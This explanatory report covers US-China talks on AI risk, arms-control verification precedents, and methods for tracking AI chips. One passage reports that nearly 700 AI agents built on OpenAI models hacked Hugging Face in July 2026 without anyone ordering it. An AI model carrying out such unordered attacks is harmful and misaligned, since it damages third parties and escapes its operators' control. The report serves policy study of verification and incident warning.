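# Verifiable agreements between the United States, China and other AI powers on weapons, biological and cyber risks, and emergency warning

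## What has been agreed so far, and what would make an agreement verifiable?

Since 2024 the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have held occasional talks about AI's dangers and what each could promise the other about them. The talks have produced a few short public statements and a plan for an emergency communication channel, but there is no treaty. How far rivals can rely on such promises depends largely on verification, the process by which one party gathers and judges evidence of whether another is keeping an agreement.

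### Four kinds of commitment

Four kinds of promise come up in these talks and related proposals. One is a commitment on human control of weapons, in which a government would promise that a person keeps a real ability to decide on, supervise and stop the use of force by its own armed forces. The promise might cover only nuclear weapons, or also autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States define human control differently.

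Commitments on biological risk are aimed mainly at private people and groups. AI is a dual-use technology that speeds up ordinary research in medicine and biology but could also help somebody make a pathogen. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing describes a worry that small groups, or even individuals, could gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. To reduce that risk, a government would have to promise to require its own companies and laboratories to take precautions, such as testing models before release or screening users.

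Cyber commitments could bar a state's own hackers from attacking hospitals or power grids, and could also cover criminals and AI developers on its territory. AI systems can also carry out attacks that nobody ordered. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built on models from the US company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. If they had hacked a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether it was under attack. The Tsinghua centre warns that a rival could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation.

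That is the argument for emergency warning, the most modest of the four. Under incident notification, a government would promise to tell the other side promptly about a dangerous event, without giving up any weapon or model.

### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, in a process called training. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards, and people often measure it in operations.

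Checking an agreement on chips is very different from checking one on model weights. Chips are manufactured goods that sit in buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Weights are data that fit on ordinary storage equipment, and anyone who has them can copy and run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no government can recall those copies. A rule about frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, is therefore most likely to work while the model still depends on a known set of chips or its developer still keeps the weights private. Even then, the weights don't show what their owner intends to use them for.

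### Treaties, political commitments and confidence-building measures

Governments can make any of the four commitments in several forms. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in the United States a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. One example is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 55 nations have endorsed (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

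Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and data exchanges, reduce suspicion without limiting what a state may have. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes one for AI that draws on the regular talks between the American and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said that even the present dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

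An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to whether it can be checked. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no inspectors. The Vienna Document, a set of transparency rules for armed forces in Europe, is only a political commitment, but it gives participating states the right to inspect one another.

### What verification requires

Three things have to be in place: a rule precise enough to break, evidence of compliance, and a judgement on that evidence.

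A hypothetical rule might bar both countries from training a model with more than 10^26 operations outside a list of declared data centres. This rule is specific enough to be broken because it sets a numerical limit and refers to a list of sites. Evidence of a breach might come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence), company records, or on-site inspection by foreign or international inspectors. Satellites might show an undeclared building with a power supply large enough for such a training run, while the owner says it hosts video streaming. People tend to forget that the parties need to settle beforehand who decides whether to believe the owner, how much doubt they will tolerate, and what follows from a finding of breach.

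Two governments can sincerely promise that AI will remain under human control and still not know what would break the promise. They would need to agree, for example, on which decisions it covers and whether a person who approves forty targets a minute is in control of them. Until they do, more inspectors and better satellites would not help, because there would be nothing definite to look for.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

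In November 2023 the United States and China recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and Camp and Bachman date the first official meeting to six months later in Geneva. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the meeting took place on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules. It also reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from the technology ministries.

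The written record from Geneva consists of two separate readouts, the summaries that governments issue after a meeting. The United States called the discussion "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to US restrictions on its AI sector, including export controls on AI chips.

That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima at the summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House announced afterwards that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman rate this as the most significant result of the exchange up to early 2025. The Lima statement was a one-sentence political commitment that did not define human control.

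Official dialogue between the two countries then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process, though at first only China formally announced this. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". When Geopolitechs reported Guo's remarks, the White House had not yet formally announced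 an AI dialogue.

The American account came from television interviews instead. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails, but that guardrails were hard to impose while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

### New York and Washington, September 2026

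By early September there was a draft agenda. Chen, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. Washington also planned to complain about distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It accused Chinese firms of doing this with American models.

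Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He proposed an incident alert system and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, within their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the earlier talks in Geneva in 2024, but in 2026 AI moved to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

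Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House issued its fact sheet late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own text on the 26th. Each contains a three-sentence passage on AI. The table compares the White House wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

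| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
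| Warning | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts match on substance but differ in wording. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and went on writing "artificial intelligence". A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text, which says "by", but not the Chinese text, which says "in". This difference looks trivial and nobody seems to have quarrelled over it, but it concerns a date, which is about the easiest thing to write down precisely.

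Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The Chinese text states, outside its AI item, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". On the day that text appeared, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Those remarks are hard to reconcile with any verification that depends on access to laboratories or data centres.

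One explanation for the thin text came a week later in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster. In it, a person involved on the Chinese side blamed lack of time and said the specifics would have to wait for the next session. The commentary lists those specifics: what counts as a major risk, which events a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. An agreement that settled these points would contain a rule that a government could break and some provision for dealing with a breach. It would still need a way to discover incidents that a government chose not to report.

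### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the coming summit to advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day. He told reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. A week later, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still listed the definition of an "incident" among the open questions.

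Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent made the main result on AI public in another CNBC interview. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke that day of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

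China's account was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Frudd and Rediff both take the military agreement from Bessent's interview and cite no written text. The Epoch Times, for which Frudd wrote, asked the White House for more information but had no answer by publication. On that evidence, the broadest promise on weapons in the record rests on one official's spoken description, and the narrower Lima sentence is better supported.

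*中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), in the Taiwanese daily UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the promised session of the AI dialogue and again placed the preparations within the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") argued that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Whether officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed, and no outcome is known.

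The United States and China have published no specific promise to each other on AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks. They have reached agreements on nuclear decisions, military uses of AI and warning each other of incidents, but there is still no published way to verify those agreements.

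## What does the history of arms control show about checking a rival?

Rival governments have been checking each other's promises about dangerous technology since the Cold War. Four regimes show how they do it: the INF and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow, the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and the inspection of civilian nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each starts from a list of what a government has declared. Items left off the list have caused much more trouble than items on it.

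### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States eliminated 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Crews exploded the missiles, burned their stages or cut them in half while inspectors from the other side watched. The Federation of American Scientists counts 129 American teams that observed these eliminations in the treaty's first three years.

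Between 30 and 90 days after the INF Treaty took effect, inspectors visited the other side's sites and inventoried its missiles. During the first three years, each country could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at designated sites, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with photographic satellites or hiding missiles from them. Many of the missiles were in allied countries, so inspections there also required those countries' consent, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes.

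Newly built missiles were harder to check, especially at a Soviet assembly plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals. The plant had once produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It now produced the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looked much the same from outside, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory gate and checked the vehicles that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, after which each side relied on national technical means.

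New START, which took effect in 2011, capped arsenals instead of abolishing a type of weapon. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. They exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile after they arrived and counted the warheads on it. Neither government could know in advance which missile would be checked, so even a few visits risked exposing false data about any of them. Unlike its predecessor, START I, the treaty had no permanent monitors at factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

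The trust did not last. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits. It expired in February 2026. Schneider (2026) warns that Russia could have used the years without inspections to load more warheads onto its missiles, and may have thousands more than most Western estimates assume. The lack of inspections is not evidence that this happened, but it makes the possibility hard to rule out, because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside each missile.

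### Chemical weapons and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. They must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also routinely inspect chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of that declared stock in July 2023.

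The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member that suspects another of hiding weapons to request a challenge inspection at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Yet the OPCW has never carried one out, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, even though Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member. One plausible reason is that an accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, which may let its rival identify the source and close it off. The threat of a challenge may still deter some governments, but we can't tell how many from a record with no inspections.

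The IAEA sets numerical targets for detecting the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to detect the loss about as fast as a country could turn the material into a weapon. The target is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

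Before 1991 these checks covered only material that a country had declared. Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret enrichment programme, partly on a site the inspectors were visiting, and the agency learned of this only after the Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's member states produced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement. A country that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to makers of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples that can reveal traces of enrichment.

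An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency could not itself punish Iran, so it reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Governments often turn down more inspection, even though it could expose hidden programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), explains that an inspector who learns enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country or out-arm it.

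Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. For a deal to hold, the watcher must see enough to catch cheating fairly reliably, but not so much that it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. For example, on a scale of openness from 0 to 100, the watcher might need at least 60 to feel confident. If the other state is safe up to 75, any level from 60 to 75 works. If it is safe only up to 40, no level works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

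Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq between the Gulf War and the US invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

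Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

The INF Treaty is an example of a compromise between checking a rival and protecting one's own secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The eventual treaty settled for a monitored gate and a sensor at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, because they thought the monitoring would still reveal enough.

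These cases show that officials worried about the trade-off, but it is harder to show that the trade-off, rather than ordinary politics, blocked each failed deal. The INF case suggests that politics matters a lot. The missiles had not changed, but Soviet leaders dropped their old objection to inspections after deciding that their military was mostly trying to hide its own waste and incompetence.

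Technical analysis also cannot settle how much checking is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

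Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would ease the trade-off, if both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies. They also expect agreements to be easier to reach between open societies, and as satellites and other sensors improve.

### Two properties of a technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they put it and how fast they could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The other variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Close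 inspection of a highly integrated technology exposes more secrets.

They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, some of which they split into periods, giving 29 cases. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Used in few places | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Countries agreed limits, with satellites doing much of the checking. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. Countries agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
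| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. Countries accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow industry. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Chemical technology falls only partly in this zone, because the weapons have a narrow military use while the civilian industry is widespread. Inspections would therefore reach many civilian firms, so chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect their trade secrets.

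Nuclear inspections work even though civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since this gave Moscow less reason to attack.

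Peaceful and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. Early Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Later the superpowers moved their nuclear missiles into underground silos but kept launching space rockets from surface pads, so the two were easy to tell apart. By the early 1970s Washington and Moscow could agree on limits without inspections. Satellite technology became harder to classify in the 1970s, because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

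Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreement to better reconnaissance satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit it to the growing difference between the rockets. Both changes happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The answer matters for AI because it affects whether to focus on better sensors or on making military systems more distinctive.

### Where AI falls

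Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because any sign of whether a system is military or civilian probably lies deep in its code, and because armed forces and companies will use AI in nearly everything they do. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors of advanced models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and would learn far more about a country from these than from a reactor.

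Others reach similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies both theories and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapon that can be counted and capped, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that older checks rest on physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm independently. There is no equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave harmfully.

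The placement may not hold for every kind of AI agreement. Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data technologies such as electricity that merely improve weapons, and they later described AI as that sort of technology. Their 29 cases therefore do not test the claim about AI directly, and the placement is an extrapolation from drones, satellites and cyber weapons.

How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it limits. A ban on military AI would require someone to tell military models from civilian ones, and this is where the dead zone argument is strongest. A limit on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would avoid that problem. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors didn't have to tell military from civilian ones. But no country wanted to give up its lorries,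 and a broad limit on AI would also sacrifice some civilian benefits.

Daley places the clusters of chips that carry out large training runs somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how visible they are. Outsiders can look for the buildings and the power supply, but it is harder to tell what the chips are computing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computations. The same cluster may also serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

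A rule about the size of training runs looks closer to agreements on warships and aircraft than to the dead zone. Large clusters are fairly easy to notice, but letting inspectors inside is risky. Past agreements of that kind relied on national intelligence or on inspections with tight limits on place and time. The comparison holds only while dangerous models need large clusters. If developers learn to train them with much less compute, or across many small sites, the rule will move closer to the dead zone.

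Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume both of those developments and are still fairly hopeful. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years. The data-centre forecast depends on equipment that still has to be built and installed, so it is better read as a research target than as a finding.

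Governments could also make military AI more distinctive, as they did with missile silos. Vaynman and Volpe suggest separate hardware, isolated networks or technical markers for AI in weapons, with a "cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce the standards. But the silos also protected the missiles from attack, and an army that wants to use the best commercial models has no comparable reason to keep its AI separate.

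### When cheating is worth the risk

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If the probability of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, this threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If G rises to 90 and L stays at 30, the threshold rises to 75%.

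This formula's biggest omission is time. It assumes that detection takes away the gain, but a cheater who has already finished may keep it. The expected result of cheating is then G − pL, and with the original numbers the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. If the penalty is only 8, even certain detection will not deter, because the cheater loses 8 and keeps 10. Under the simpler formula, the threshold would have been 56%, and a moderately good inspectorate would have seemed enough.

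This is why the IAEA sets its targets in months as well as kilograms. AI leaves less time to respond to a violation. Suppose auditors read a data centre's logs once a year and catch every forbidden training run. On average, they would still learn of a run six months after it ended, by which time its owner could easily have copied the weights. Daley makes the same point and calls for monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that rise in steps.

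Coe and Vaynman's model brings in speed directly. Leaving aside the discounting of future benefits, their condition for deterring secret arming is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, τ is the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded, and S is what the agreement is worth compared with having none. W is the advantage from success and k is the cost of trying. Suppose, for example, that S = 5, W = 20 and k = 0.5. If the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, the chance of detection must be at least about 22%. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 63%, so a country that can arm faster must be watched much more closely.

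Neither formula allows for false alarms. If monitors often accuse a country that is keeping its promise, it has less reason to comply, because it may be punished either way. On the other hand, a violation is more likely to be detected the longer it continues. If the chance of detection is 10% each year, a violation that lasts three years has a 27% chance of being detected.

The penalty L is the least certain number because it represents how other governments would respond to a breach, and they may not know that until one happens.

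### Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States had to decide whether Russia was violating the INF Treaty. American officials identified worrying Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and formally found Russia in violation in July 2014. The violation involved a ground-launched cruise missile, but Washington did not publish its Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017.

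US intelligence later explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty also allowed. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile of the banned range.

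Inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States made its case from its own intelligence. It gave Moscow the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests, but published little of the evidence. Russia at first denied that the missile existed, and later said that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Russia also accused the United States of violations, for example by saying that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve them.

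Russia had meanwhile begun to deploy the missile, apparently in December 2016. At the last talks, in January 2019, it offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused, arguing that looking at a missile does not show how far it flies, and demanded that Russia destroy it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

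The United States detected the missile about eight years before Russia deployed it. It had much more trouble convincing others and finding a response that would change Russia's mind. NATO's members did not jointly declare a violation until December 2018. The Obama administration protested and reviewed its options, and the Trump administration added economic measures and research on a US missile. None of these steps harmed Russia enough to outweigh the missile's value to it.

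Withdrawal was a poor punishment, because it freed Russia from the ban as well. President Trump also withdrew because he wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the same range.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty if a country's best evidence of a breach came from spies or intercepted messages that it did not want to reveal. It would help if the parties agreed beforehand on what evidence an accuser must show, and on penalties milder than leaving the agreement.

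### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted international inspectors in its civilian industries. It is an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW inspects its chemical plants. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. That status exempts its weapons from inspection, but the IAEA may inspect the civilian nuclear facilities that China chooses to list. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though a narrower one than countries without nuclear weapons accept.

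China has let foreign soldiers inspect its troops. A 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limits military forces within 100 kilometres of China's borders with those countries and provides for mutual inspections there. China has also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would allow on-site inspections, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it is not in force.

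China has stayed out of the treaties under which inspectors count nuclear missiles, including INF and New START. In 2020 it declined an American invitation to join talks with Russia on a successor to New START, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi note that China, Russia and the United States all express support for arms control but disagree profoundly about what it is for and what must come first. Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider limits until it has caught up.

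Coe and Vaynman's trade-off offers another explanation. A country with a small nuclear force depends more on its enemies not knowing exactly where its missiles are, so the same inspection would endanger China more than it would the United States. This reasoning may also apply to AI if China has fewer large data centres to lose. But China has accepted inspections of its chemical plants, which suggests that it does not object to inspectors as such.

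## Can one country find and count another's AI chips?

The missile and chemical weapons treaties began with each government declaring what it had. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement would likewise have governments declare their chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips. Analysts compare different types by converting them into "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100 chip.

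Chips are easier to track than the buildings that house them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips at the time, while there were tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, which used most of their power for work other than AI. An owner can also spread chips across many ordinary-looking buildings.

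### Production records and registers

Monitors could start the count at the factory by recording each chip's serial number as it left the production line. The buyer would then register where the chip was installed, and later owners would update the entry. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up such a register in under a year. Tracking the main chip-making machines as well would probably prevent secret production for some years.

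Older chips are a problem because millions of them were already in use and nobody had tracked them centrally. New production shrinks their share of the world's supply, but a secret project needs only a certain number of chips, and the old stock is large enough to provide it.

China also makes its own AI chips, so records of their production would have to come from China. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to estimates cited by Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

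China's main shortage in making AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these chips need. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A foreign government can use this estimate to set a rough upper limit on how many domestically made chips China could be hiding.

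Imported chips are harder to count. According to the Russian outlet ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China has access to computing power worth 4.6 million H100s. The figure includes legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad. Buyers of smuggled chips have a reason to keep them off any register. Rented capacity abroad accounts for about 1 million of the 4.6 million now, and the institute expects it to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Even a complete inventory of the chips in China would then miss nearly a third of the total, unless the host countries joined the agreement and recorded who was renting.

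Even the US government may not have a reliable figure for China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an outside estimate and expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible one.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Engineers could equip chips to prove roughly where they are. A server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, because a round trip over that distance takes at least 30 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

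The server must also know which chip is answering. Each chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Somebody who extracted the key could load it onto another computer in Singapore and ship the real chip to Beijing. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state with physical access to them. They expected location checks to take two to four years to develop. A year later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms and thought two to five more years realistic.

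A quicker option is to enclose an existing chip and a small secure processor in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that development would take one to two years, and manufacture and fitting another year. Technicians need physical access to the chip, so this only works for chips that somebody has already found. Each government would also need to be confident that the other had not built a back door into the device.

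### Satellite images and electricity

A large data centre needs substations, backup generators and rows of cooling units, and commercial satellites can photograph all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives examples of what overhead images can reveal. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

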